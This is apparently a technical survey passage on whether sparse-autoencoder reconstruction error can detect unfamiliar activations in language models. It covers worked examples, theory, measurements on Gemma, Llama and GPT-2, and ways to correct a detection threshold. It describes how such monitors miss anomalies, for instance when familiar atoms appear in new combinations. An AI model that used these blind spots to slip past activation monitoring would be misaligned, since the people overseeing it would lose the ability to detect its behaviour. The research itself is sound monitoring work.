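Principal component analysis keeps a single subspace, and its residual is the squared distance from an activation to that subspace. After subtracting the mean, any sum of activations with zero residual also has zero residual. This isn't always true with a sparse dictionary, because two activations that each need two atoms may need four when added together, which can exceed the sparsity limit.

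A union of subspaces also works better than a single subspace when inputs are varied. Suppose a model handles a thousand kinds of text, each using its own 20 directions. A single subspace containing all of these directions could easily fill the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, making the reconstruction error zero for every input. A union of a thousand 20-dimensional subspaces would fit all thousand kinds of text exactly and still exclude nearly all other vectors.

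However, a dictionary can also reconstruct activations outside those thousand subspaces, because it allows any selection of atoms. For example, it can combine ten atoms from recipes with ten from case law, even if no training text contained that mixture.

### Four activations

A dictionary in three dimensions is enough to show both a missed anomaly and a false alarm. Its atoms are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.6,-0.8,0)$. A code may use at most two atoms, with no negative strengths.

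| Activation | Familiar? | Best code | Squared error | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,-4,0)$ | yes | fourth atom at 5 | 0 | 0% |
| $(0,2,2)$ | no | second and third atoms at 2 | 0 | 0% |
| $(-3,0,4)$ | no | third atom at 4 | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| $(2,2,2)$ | yes | any two of the first three atoms at 2 | 4 of 12 | 33% |

The reconstruction error flags $(-3,0,4)$ as unfamiliar because no atom has a negative first coordinate. It does not flag $(0,2,2)$. The second and third atoms were each common in the training text but never occurred on the same token, and the dictionary contains no information about which atoms occur together. The error gives a false alarm on $(2,2,2)$ because the code can represent only two of its three properties, even though all three are familiar in combination. A threshold between 33% and 36% would separate the last two rows, but no threshold can separate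 the first two because their errors are equal. If a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.625.

Other settings lead to other mistakes. If a code may use three atoms, $(2,2,2)$ has no error, but neither does any other activation without negative coordinates, so reconstruction error misses any unfamiliar inputs among them. The error for $(-3,0,4)$ is still 9.

If strengths may be negative, $(-3,0,4)$ is the first atom at $-3$ plus the third at 4, and the detector misses it too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tests dictionaries of this kind, which keep the $k$ strengths with the largest absolute values. They make better use of their atoms, because one atom can replace each pair of nearly opposite atoms that dictionaries restricted to positive strengths often contain. But an atom learned for one property also rebuilds the opposite property, so a detector can miss that opposite even if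 the training text never contained it.

### Half of a likelihood

A simple probabilistic model shows what the error leaves out. Suppose each activation arises in two steps: a code $z$ occurs with probability $p(z)$, and Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction is then added to $Dz$. The improbability of the activation and its code together is

$$-\log p(x, z) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{2\sigma^2} \;-\; \log p(z) \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

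The first term of the likelihood measures how improbable the activation is given its code, and it equals the squared reconstruction error up to a scale factor. The second term measures how improbable the code is, and the reconstruction error does not include it.

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and natural logarithms, the first term is 4.5 for $(-3,0,4)$, 2 for $(2,2,2)$ and 0 for $(0,2,2)$. If fewer than one training token in a million activated the second and third atoms together, $-\log p(z)$ is at least 13.8 for $(0,2,2)$. If the codes for the other two activations are common, $(0,2,2)$ is by far the least probable of the three, even though it has no reconstruction error.

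The L1 penalty in the original training loss applies to the code and amounts to assuming that each strength independently follows the same exponential distribution. Adding this penalty back would not help with the unseen pair, because it is $4\lambda$ for the code of $(0,2,2)$ and $5\lambda$ for the code of the familiar $(3,-4,0)$.

Suresh and colleagues instead propose a score based on how often each atom is active on training examples. This score penalizes rare atoms but still doesn't single out a rare pair of common atoms. Detecting such pairs requires a model of which atoms occur together. With 16,384 atoms there are 134 million pairs, and many harmless ones will be absent from any sample of text.

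The Mahalanobis distance omits less than reconstruction error does, but it relies on a cruder model. Half its square is the full negative log-probability under a single Gaussian, up to a constant, so it is also sensitive to a familiar direction at an unfamiliar strength. For example, the activation $(3000,-4000,0)$ is a thousand times longer than a familiar one, yet the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly by setting the fourth atom's coefficient to 5,000. Its Mahalanobis distance under a Gaussian fitted to normal activations would be extremely large.

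The likelihood interpretation of reconstruction error also assumes that noise is equally large in every direction. If a dictionary's usual errors are much larger in some directions than in others, an error of 4 in a direction with large usual errors is less surprising than an error of 4 elsewhere, but both have the same squared length.

### Missing atoms and encoder mistakes

The errors in the table assume the best possible code. A sparse autoencoder computes its code in one step and may not find it. Researchers call the shortfall the amortization gap, because the encoder pays for the search once, during training, instead of searching afresh for each activation. The error then has two parts:

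$$\|x - Dz_{\text{enc}}\|^2 = \min_{\|z\|_0 \le k} \|x - Dz\|^2 + \text{encoder error},$$

where $z_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder's code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the second part is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

The simplest encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each atom and keeps the two largest positive values. For $(3,-4,0)$ the inner products are 3, −4, 0 and 5. The encoder keeps the fourth atom at 5 and the first at 3, which gives the reconstruction $(6,-4,0)$. The squared error is 9, the same as for the unfamiliar $(-3,0,4)$, even though $(3,-4,0)$ is exactly five times the fourth atom.

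Training would adjust the encoder's weights, but it could not remove the problem everywhere. The provisional strength of the first atom is a linear function of the activation. To measure that atom correctly at every strength, the function must give 1 on $(1,0,0)$, and it should give 0 on $(0,1,0)$. It then gives 0.6 on $(0.6,-0.8,0)$, where it should give 0. Correcting this value would require the function to give 0.75 on $(0,1,0)$, which would cause an error for activations along the second atom.

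*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version. An activation with $M$ dimensions represents $N$ possible properties, of which at most $K$ are active at once (with $K$ at least 2). $M$ is smaller than $N$ but at least $K \log(N/K)$, which is large enough for an ideal method to recover every code. Under a further condition on the geometry of the atoms, no encoder made of one linear map followed by a nonlinearity can close the gap. As in the example, this is because the list of provisional strengths has $N$ entries but can vary in only $M$ dimensions. The theorem covers all possible sparse codes, so it proves that the gap exists but doesn't show how large it is on ordinary activations.

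To measure the gap, researchers can keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a slower search. In the example, matching pursuit rebuilds $(3,-4,0)$ exactly and leaves the reconstruction of $(-3,0,4)$ unchanged. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active atoms per token. They used gradient pursuit, a greedy search, with the same number of atoms for each token as the original encoder had used. It lowered the fraction of variance unexplained by only 3 to 5%. A greedy search can miss the best code, so the encoder's true share of the error may be somewhat larger.

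*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports a bigger effect from an encoder that refines its code over five steps. The dictionary was trained together with the new encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect. Mean squared error fell from 0.318 to 0.001 on synthetic unit-length vectors that were exact sparse sums of random atoms, and from 0.179 to 0.148 on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A weak encoder can cause nearly all of the error when the data fit the theory perfectly, but more than four fifths of the error on real activations remained with the better encoder.

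The encoder may also affect which atoms training finds. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), replacing a trained encoder with an iterative solver on the same frozen dictionary gave worse results than learning a dictionary with that solver from the start, and the learned atoms were the main limitation. A plausible explanation is that training adapts the atoms to the codes the one-step encoder can produce.

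After a better search has removed the encoder's mistakes, the remaining error can have several causes. The dictionary may lack an atom, as with $(-3,0,4)$, or the activation may have more properties than the code can include, as with $(2,2,2)$. In the example, allowing a third atom distinguishes these two causes because it removes only the second error. The difference would be less clear in a real dictionary, where enough atoms together can approximate almost any direction. Error may also remain because part of the activation has no sparse description.

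Replacing the encoder with a better search does not necessarily improve detection. Training fits the encoder to combinations that occur in the dictionary's training data, so it may encode an unseen pair such as $(0,2,2)$ badly and produce a reconstruction error where an exact search would produce none. Replacing the encoder would then remove some correct alarms along with the false ones.

### Can a dictionary flag what it never contained?

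Participants in an online forum for AI alignment researchers also discussed missing atoms. The person who started the exchange argued that dictionary learning is a bad tool for anomaly detection because the dictionary has to be fitted to a dataset, which would already have to contain the anomaly. The same person suggested looking for a way to learn a dictionary without a dataset, perhaps by sampling activations at random and estimating which of them are normal for the model.

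One reply to the objection is that if a crucial atom is missing, the autoencoder should reconstruct the activation unusually badly, and this error can serve as the warning. The objection applies to a detector that relies on a particular atom becoming active, such as one for deception. A detector based on error needs no atom for the anomaly, as $(-3,0,4)$ shows. But the reply works only if the existing atoms cannot substitute for the missing one. An anomaly that is a new combination of old properties leaves no error, and a new property can also go undetected if its direction happens to lie close to a sum of a few atoms.

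Another participant doubted that sparsity would help, because this kind of detector uses the code only to rebuild the activation, so any limit on capacity should work. An ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle layer would probably be easier to train, unless a sparse one was already available. The reply was that a narrow autoencoder loses whatever lies off some low-dimensional surface, while a sparse one loses whatever a few atoms cannot express. Which makes the better detector depends on whether a low-dimensional surface or a combination of a few atoms better matches how the model itself generalizes, and on which anomalies one wants to catch.

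The variety of text is a reason to prefer sparse dictionaries to principal component analysis. It is a weaker reason to prefer them to a deep autoencoder with a narrow middle layer, because the autoencoder can learn a curved surface that follows many different kinds of data. Availability may matter more in practice, since several popular open models already have published dictionaries.

The discussion also included suggestions to use the code instead of the error. One was to look for unusual correlations between atoms, which could catch $(0,2,2)$ even with an autoencoder trained only on normal data. Another was to fit the dictionary to a mixture of trusted and untrusted data, then learn from the trusted part which atoms are normally active. The dictionary could then contain atoms for anomalies without anyone identifying the anomalies first.

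In a related discussion, a commenter questioned whether unusual behavior has to come with unusual activations. In an unfamiliar environment, a model might misapply what it learned while its activations still look ordinary. If so, a small reconstruction error would accurately reflect the activations but provide no reassurance about the model's behavior.

### When the atoms are the true ones

A large error would be easier to interpret if the atoms corresponded to the properties the model uses, because a missing atom would then mean a missing property. Identifiability theory is the study of when data determine the atoms and the codes uniquely.

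Even a known dictionary may not determine the codes, as with the activation $(4,3)$ in the K-SVD example, which had two exact codes. Besides low coherence, a standard condition that rules this out is the lower restricted isometry property,

$$\|Dv\| \ge \gamma \|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ non-zero entries},$$

with $\gamma$ greater than zero. If two codes of at most $k$ atoms rebuild the same activation, their difference $v$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $Dv = 0$. The condition then forces $v = 0$, so the codes are the same. Checking the condition on a trained dictionary is much harder than stating it. Mendoza-Smith notes that certifying restricted isometry is NP-hard, and offers a related uniqueness theorem as motivation for a dictionary design, without claiming that the trained dictionaries satisfy it.

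When the atoms are also unknown, the theory needs stronger assumptions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every representation is an exact sum of at most $K$ of $M$ atoms with nonnegative strengths, and that the dictionary meets the isometry condition above. They also assume that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together somewhere, with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, the true dictionary is the only one with $M$ atoms that meets the isometry condition and reconstructs every representation exactly using at most $K$ atoms per input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ atoms needs at least $2K$ of them on some input to reconstruct everything exactly, and no dictionary can do so with fewer than $K$ atoms on every input.

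In one illustration, a person always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins one word for the pair. The word keeps descriptions short until a tree appears by itself. Describing that tree takes two words, the one for the pair and another for "no sidewalk".

The assumption about combinations is demanding. If it held for the dictionary's training text, no combination of $K$ atoms would be unfamiliar, so a detector would only need to find missing atoms and unusual strengths.

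A second theorem by Peng and colleagues is closer to practice. It covers a dictionary with only $m$ atoms, fewer than the true number, whose average squared error on its training data is within a constant factor of the best possible. The limit on active atoms must equal the true $K$, and every atom must sometimes occur without any given other atom. Each input must also have exactly $K$ active atoms, with strengths spread over their whole range. Let $p_i$ be the share of training inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. The dictionary approximately recovers atom $i$ whenever

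$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The atom has to be common compared with all the atoms that don't fit into the dictionary put together. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the number of atoms guaranteed in this way grows like $\sqrt{m}$, so doubling it takes a dictionary four times as large. In simulations the dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the bound promises.

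A related theorem covers cases where one property implies another, as jazz implies music. The atoms for these properties no longer have unique directions, but a large enough dictionary should still have one atom that responds to music and another that responds to jazz.

The guarantee thus covers atoms that are common in the dictionary's training data. Even under these favorable assumptions, an error caused by a missing atom does not show whether the model's training data also had few or no examples of that atom.

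Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. As predicted, about 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries of 16,384 atoms fitted to different datasets shared 26 to 59% of their atoms, while principal components fitted to the same datasets shared at most 15%.

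Two atoms counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. A similarity that high is far beyond chance in thousands of dimensions, but it is a loose standard for reconstruction, because a single atom at that angle to the true direction leaves 51% of the squared length unexplained. Two dictionaries could therefore share most of their atoms by this measure and still give quite different errors for the same input.

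Researchers have also found that dictionaries differ between training runs on identical data, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* studies when two runs must agree. One of its theorems shows that two runs can disagree even if they learn the same atoms. For some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs.

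Another theorem gives sufficient conditions for the atoms and codes of two runs to agree, apart from order and signs, within a margin that shrinks to zero as the error does. Both runs must have a small error on almost all of the data. The isometry condition must hold for the union of any two supports that occur, which is much easier to estimate from samples than the full condition. The supports must vary enough that no two atoms always appear together, and the strengths must vary too.

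A small reconstruction error is one of the theorem's premises, so a large error means only that the theorem gives no reason to trust the code for that input. A small error on an unfamiliar input isn't a reason to trust the code either, because the theorem applies only to the distribution on which its conditions hold.

Other results need different assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where almost every input has a single active property. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of properties to be unknown, but it identifies only the smallest set that accounts for the data, and it needs at least as many data points as properties. *Methodological disaster zone* expresses doubt that the conditions for full identifiability are likely to arise in real-world settings.

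Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, trace the difficulty to the training loss, which depends only on one layer's activations, not on the computation that produced them or the layers that will use them. They prove that the spectrum of an operator describing how activations change from layer to layer can be recovered from data, but concede that this spectrum does not break an activation into readable parts. The loss's omissions also limit reconstruction error as a warning, since even a small error may remove something the next layer depends on.

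## What the error contains on ordinary text

An operator might set the threshold so that 5% of familiar tokens exceed it. The more the error varies across familiar text, the larger the rise needed to put an unfamiliar token above that threshold. The false alarms could also come from the same kinds of familiar token every time, perhaps chemical names or table entries.

### Predicting the size of the error

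Engels and colleagues looked for such a pattern in 329 published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each because errors tend to be smaller there. This left about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of them they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, to predict the squared error:

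$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 \approx a^\top x + c.$$

On the remaining 97,000, the probe explained roughly 70 to 95% of the variance in error size in most settings. The figure was lower in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few.

The encoder and decoder compute the error from the activation alone, so a sufficiently flexible predictor could always get it exactly right. It is surprising that a linear predictor comes so close. Engels and colleagues suggest that atoms missing from the dictionary explain this. Suppose the dictionary lacks two perpendicular atoms of length 1, whose properties always have strengths 3 and 2 when present. The squared error is then 9 when only the first property is present, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. A linear predictor can match these values exactly by adding three times the activation's component along the first atom to twice its component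 along the second. If the strengths vary or the directions overlap, the prediction is only approximate.

Token identity, the number of active atoms, the length of the activation and the model's own prediction loss were all much worse predictors than the full activation, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. In most layers, then, how hard a token is to reconstruct depends a lot on its context. Engels and colleagues divided the activations at random, so tokens from the same passages appear in both the fitting and the test data, and the probe might do worse on new documents.

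The pattern persists in larger dictionaries, which mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues multiplied each token's error under a small dictionary by a single constant and found that the result closely matched its error under a larger one. The match weakened as the difference in size between the two dictionaries grew.

Much of the variation in the error is therefore systematic variation within familiar text, so a threshold on the raw error partly sorts tokens by kind. Engels and colleagues did not aim to compare familiar and unfamiliar text. The error could still work as a warning, because an unfamiliar input might produce an error far above what the probe predicts. But a high error alone is weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar if some ordinary contexts regularly produce high errors.

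### Linear and nonlinear error

The probe predicts only the size of the error. Engels and colleagues also fitted a linear map to predict the whole error vector, which was harder. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, and less for wider dictionaries and for those with more active atoms.

These percentages are averages over coordinates, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading them as shares of the total error. For example, if the error has variance 9 along one coordinate and 1 along another, and the map explains 20% of the first and 80% of the second, the average is 50%, but the map explains only 2.6 of the 10 units of variance, or 26%.

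Engels and colleagues found that the error predicted by the map has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, which suggests that the map does more than correct for length. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so a map that only corrected for this shrinkage would still predict some of the error, but the cosine similarity would be near 1.

They call the part of the error that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". A missing atom tends to produce linear error, because the lost part is the activation's component along a fixed direction. An encoder mistake tends to produce nonlinear error, because whether it happens depends on which strengths pass a cutoff. In the earlier example, the encoder made such a mistake when it added the first atom to the code for $(3,-4,0)$.

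Their proposed model has three sources of error: atoms the dictionary lacks, a dense part of the activation that no small set of directions can capture, and mistakes the dictionary introduces when it estimates the atoms it has. They suggest that linear error consists mostly of the first two and nonlinear error mostly of the third. To check this, they treated a dictionary's reconstructions as if they were true activations, so that the correct atoms were known. They then deleted some atoms and added noise, either to the activations to imitate the dense part or to the new reconstructions to imitate mistakes. Their estimates of the two quantities had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. A similar test on sums of random vectors did not work as expected, so the method may depend on structure that random directions lack.

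On real activations, several tests separate the two parts:

| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe predict its size? | Well | Notably less well |
| Variance that a new dictionary fitted to it leaves unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| How well a language model can describe the new atoms | About 5 points better | About 5 points worse |
| Effect of a wider dictionary, in the middle layers | Shrinks | Stays roughly constant |
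| Effect on the model's prediction loss | In proportion to its size, perhaps slightly more | In proportion to its size |

The second and third rows come from a single dictionary with about 16,000 atoms, and the differences are modest. The new dictionary left more than half the variance unexplained even for the linear part. The fourth row is stronger evidence because it compares many dictionaries, but its result holds only for the two middle layers with the most data. In the other layers Engels and colleagues examined, nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew.

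Gradient pursuit, the better search for codes described earlier, barely changed the nonlinear part of the error. This is some evidence against the idea that nonlinear error consists of the dictionary's mistakes, unless the mistakes are in the atoms or the greedy search misses the same codes that the encoder misses. Reconstructions from dictionaries for the preceding layer's residual stream and for the attention and feed-forward outputs predicted only 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error.

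A detector that treats only linear error as a sign of missing atoms could miss new properties, because the linear map learns from familiar text. If familiar activations hardly vary along some direction, the map has little basis for predicting an error there, and a new property along that direction could end up in the nonlinear part. This split can also change with the domain, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats it on clinical text.

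### The error floor

The gains from adding atoms diminish as a dictionary grows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fitted TopK dictionaries to GPT-2 small and to models of the GPT-4 family, with up to 16 million atoms. A curve that falls toward a positive constant matched their errors substantially better than one that falls toward zero. Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at about 60 active atoms:

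$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317},$$

where $m$ is the number of atoms. The formula gives 31% unexplained variance for 16,384 atoms and 22% for about a million. Halving the part above the floor takes about nine times as many atoms, and no number of atoms brings the curve below 18.6%.

Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor. They suggest that activations may contain some structure other than sparse sums, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. A test on pure Gaussian noise of the same dimension supports the idea. Shi and colleagues report that the error on noise scaled roughly as the number of atoms to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 activations. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in atoms would cut the error on noise by only about a quarter.

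The floor is an extrapolation, though, and cannot hold for dictionaries of every size. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active atom, by having an atom for every possible activation. Its error would be zero on every input, so the error could not be used to detect unfamiliar ones. The floor therefore reflects a trend over practical sizes with current training methods. Shi and colleagues add that there is no known derivation of the floor from superposition, and that curved features do not by themselves imply one, since more atoms can approximate a curve more closely.

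In the middle layers, Engels and colleagues extend the roughly constant nonlinear error as a horizontal line, which lies below the fitted floor. If both trends continue, even very wide dictionaries will leave some linear error as well as nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues attribute this linear error to the dense part of the activation.

A wider dictionary lowers the error on familiar text but may also lower it on unfamiliar inputs, so it does not necessarily widen the gap between the two errors that a detector relies on.

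A low error on familiar text does not show that the dictionary has found the right atoms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known properties. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the properties. According to Shi and colleagues, almost all of the recovered properties were among the most frequent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that, in many settings, dictionaries reconstruct the activations of a randomly initialized model about as well as those of a trained one. The random model has learned nothing about language, so a good reconstruction score can reflect regularities in the text and the architecture. A detector that relies on this score might respond to unusual wording and miss an unusual use of what the model has learned.

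### Position and frequency

Lieberum and colleagues found that, after the rapid rise over the first few tokens, the error follows a different curve at each of the three sites inside a block of Gemma 2 9B. For attention outputs, it is essentially flat after 100 tokens. For feed-forward outputs, it peaks at about the tenth token and then declines slightly. On the residual stream, it keeps rising for longer and levels off more gradually. The error may behave differently again beyond the length of text used to fit the dictionary, which the next section covers.

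Reconstruction error also depends on how common a token is, at least in a simple setting. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) ran GPT-2 small on single tokens, with no context except the marker that opens a text. Common tokens had lower errors than rare ones in the three layers they plotted. They attribute this to imbalance in the dictionary's training data, where some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. Minimizing average error favors the common sequences, for the same reason that Hawkins and colleagues gave for autoencoders in general. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens.

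A rare surname could therefore look more unfamiliar than a strange argument written in common words. It is less clear how far this applies to running text. Dooms and Wilhelm found that an activation late in a prompt usually still resembles the activation of its last token alone, which suggests that the effect also occurs there. But Engels and colleagues compared predictors of the error and found that token identity predicted it poorly beyond the first layers.

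Dooms and Wilhelm propose giving the dictionary a lookup table with one vector per token. The decoder adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction, leaving the atoms to represent what the context contributes:

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c + v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the table's entry for token $t$. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these dictionaries reached the same reconstruction accuracy with about 25% fewer active atoms. On three layers of Pythia 1.4B, a larger open model, the relative rise in prediction loss after substituting the reconstruction was also smaller, for example 4.5% instead of 7.6% at layer 12. They caution that they had not trained the Pythia dictionaries fully.

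### Does the error disturb the model more than noise would?

Squared error weights all directions equally, although changes in some directions affect the model's output more than others. In early 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either the dictionary's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. He used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much each replacement changed the model's next-token probabilities. In the residual stream, the divergence was about 2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstruction as for the random point. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so shrinkage was not the cause.

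The result seemed to mean that dictionaries lose exactly the information that matters most to the model's output, but the random points may also have been too harmless for a fair comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, of which the model uses only 500, all equally. A random change puts about half its squared length into the unused dimensions, while a reconstruction error lies entirely in the used ones if both the activations and the atoms do. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the error would cause about twice as much divergence as a random change of the same length, even if it were completely random within the used dimensions.

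Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used more realistic random vectors, with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They found that moving an activation toward another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it toward one of these random vectors, but they did not test dictionary errors. Their comparison was also flawed, because moving from $x$ toward a target means adding a multiple of the target minus $x$, which partly erases the original activation. A dictionary's error does not necessarily do this.

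Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided the erasure by adding the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching covariance. They reran Gurnee's experiment on about two million tokens and confirmed his result for fully random directions. With the new baselines, however, the disturbance was generally much closer to that of the reconstruction, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. Engels and colleagues go too far in describing the effect as disappearing, since Lee and Heimersheim still found considerable variation between layers. Heimersheim also added a note to the earlier post saying he had become less confident in its result about sensitive directions.

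The better baseline removes most of the reason to think that dictionary errors are unusually harmful, because they disturb the model roughly as much as other changes along directions in which activations normally vary. But real activations still have structure that a collection of atoms does not reproduce. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from atoms with realistic statistics. These were closer to real activations than simple mixtures were, but they lacked the region around real activations where small changes hardly affect the output.

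The size of the error is an inconsistent measure of how much it matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that isolated the part of a concept's vector along directions that strongly influence the model's output. This part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was swapped. The experiment used proprietary models, and it does not show that dictionaries miss this part. They also describe the reverse case, in which a dictionary used 593 atoms for a high-variance direction that had no effect on the output after the first position. A poor fit along that direction could trigger an alarm about something that does not affect the output.

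Lee and Heimersheim note that dictionaries trained end-to-end to preserve the model's output generally have large squared errors but change its predictions little. An operator who applied an ordinary dictionary's error threshold to one of these would constantly flag familiar text.

### Correcting for ordinary variation

These findings suggest comparing a token's error with the normal error for similar tokens. To correct for position, one could subtract the average error at the same position in familiar text, or skip the early tokens as Engels and colleagues did. To correct for token identity, one could compare the error on each occurrence with the errors on the same token in familiar text, though rare tokens would have few such occurrences. A lookup table like that of Dooms and Wilhelm builds a baseline for each token into the reconstruction.

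The most general correction uses the linear probe. After fitting it to familiar text, a detector could score each token by the error that the probe does not predict:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 - (a^\top x + c).$$

None of these studies tested a corrected threshold on unfamiliar inputs. Dooms and Wilhelm evaluated their table for reconstruction and interpretability, and Engels and colleagues used their probe to study the error.

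Subtracting the probe's prediction from the error could make unfamiliar tokens much easier to detect. If errors are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups, and average one standard deviation higher on unfamiliar tokens than on familiar ones, the raw error has an AUROC of 0.76. If the probe explains 80% of the variance on familiar text, the leftover error has a standard deviation only 45% as large. The AUROC then rises to 0.94, provided the probe predicts none of the increase on unfamiliar tokens and the leftover error has the same spread for both groups.

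But the probe is applied to the same activation that the unfamiliar input has changed, so it may predict a larger error for that input. If it predicts 80% of the rise in error, the correction subtracts most of the signal that the input is unfamiliar, along with the ordinary variation, and the AUROC falls to 0.62. Under these assumptions, the correction helps only if the probe predicts less than about 55% of the rise.

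## Controlled shifts: longer contexts, typos and style

Correcting for ordinary variation is useful only if unfamiliar inputs raise reconstruction error. This is hard to test with text from the web, because outsiders rarely know what data a large model was trained on. Some researchers have therefore created unfamiliar inputs themselves, by making texts longer than those used to fit the dictionary, adding typos to clean stories, or giving Shakespeare to a model trained only on children's stories.

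### Texts longer than the dictionary's

GPT-2 small can process passages of up to 1,024 tokens. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* provides dictionaries for it, which their creator trained on passages of only 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. On short passages, they explain 98% of the variance at layer 2 and 91% at layer 10, and substituting their reconstructions raises the model's prediction loss from 3.3 to at most 3.57. Another researcher got much worse results when he evaluated them on prompts of any length. When he limited his prompts to 128 tokens, his results agreed with the original evaluation.

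In 2024, two researchers, one of whom had made the dictionaries, ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through the model in passages of 1,024 tokens and averaged the error and L0 at each position. The text came from the same collection as the dictionaries' training data, so only the positions were new. Both measures stayed normal up to position 128 and then rose steeply, most of all in layers 1 to 4. The last layer's dictionary worked normally until about the 200th token. The activation vectors were very slightly shorter at late positions, so their length could not explain the rise.

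The model itself can handle longer passages. In the Children's Book Test, it reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a noun missing from the next one. GPT-2 small got 41.9% of 1,000 such questions right. When the researchers replaced an early layer's activations with reconstructions, accuracy fell to about zero. With later layers, the model kept about two thirds of its accuracy. A detector based on these dictionaries would therefore flag almost any long document partway through, even though texts of that length are unfamiliar only relative to the dictionaries' training data, not GPT-2's.

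*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* explains the failure at the input to the first block. There the activation is simply

$$x = t + p,$$

where $t$ is the vector for the token and $p$ is one of 1,024 vectors that GPT-2 learned for the positions. The dictionary has about 50 atoms for position among its 24,576. Most of them cover a range of neighboring positions. Before the ReLU, the strength of such an atom roughly follows a sine wave along the text, and only one stretch of the wave lies above zero within the first 128 positions. If the wave peaks at position 50 and has a period of 300, for example, the atom becomes active again around position 350, and the code then places the token far too early in the text. Atoms for particular tokens also go wrong. One that should respond to arrows such as "->" became active on the word fragment "leep".

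The error at these positions is larger than if the dictionary had returned a random vector about as long as the activation $x$. In 768 dimensions, such a vector is nearly perpendicular to $x$, so its squared error would be about $2\|x\|^2$. A code with no active atoms would have a squared error of roughly $\|x\|^2$ or less. The best possible code does at least as well, so more than half of the error must come from the encoder rather than from missing atoms for the later positions.

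In later layers, the position vector is only a small part of an activation with a much larger norm. One of the two researchers doubted that it could explain much of the error there, and the cause has not been established.

Most current models use rotary embeddings instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. Rotary embeddings rotate the vectors that attention compares, so that the result depends on the distance between two tokens. Dictionaries for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, do not seem to break down on longer texts. He and colleagues fitted dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, which also uses them, to texts of at most 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the dictionaries' training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The documents came from a different collection, so length may not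 explain the whole increase.

The researchers who tested GPT-2 small also shifted the activations without changing the text. They replaced one layer's activations with reconstructions, let the model continue, and applied the later layers' dictionaries to the result. They used only the first 100 tokens, where the dictionaries normally work well. The error tended to rise in the later layers, and L0 usually rose too. The researchers had no firm explanation, but the pattern suggests that a disturbance inside the model can raise the error even when the text is ordinary.

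### Typos in clean stories

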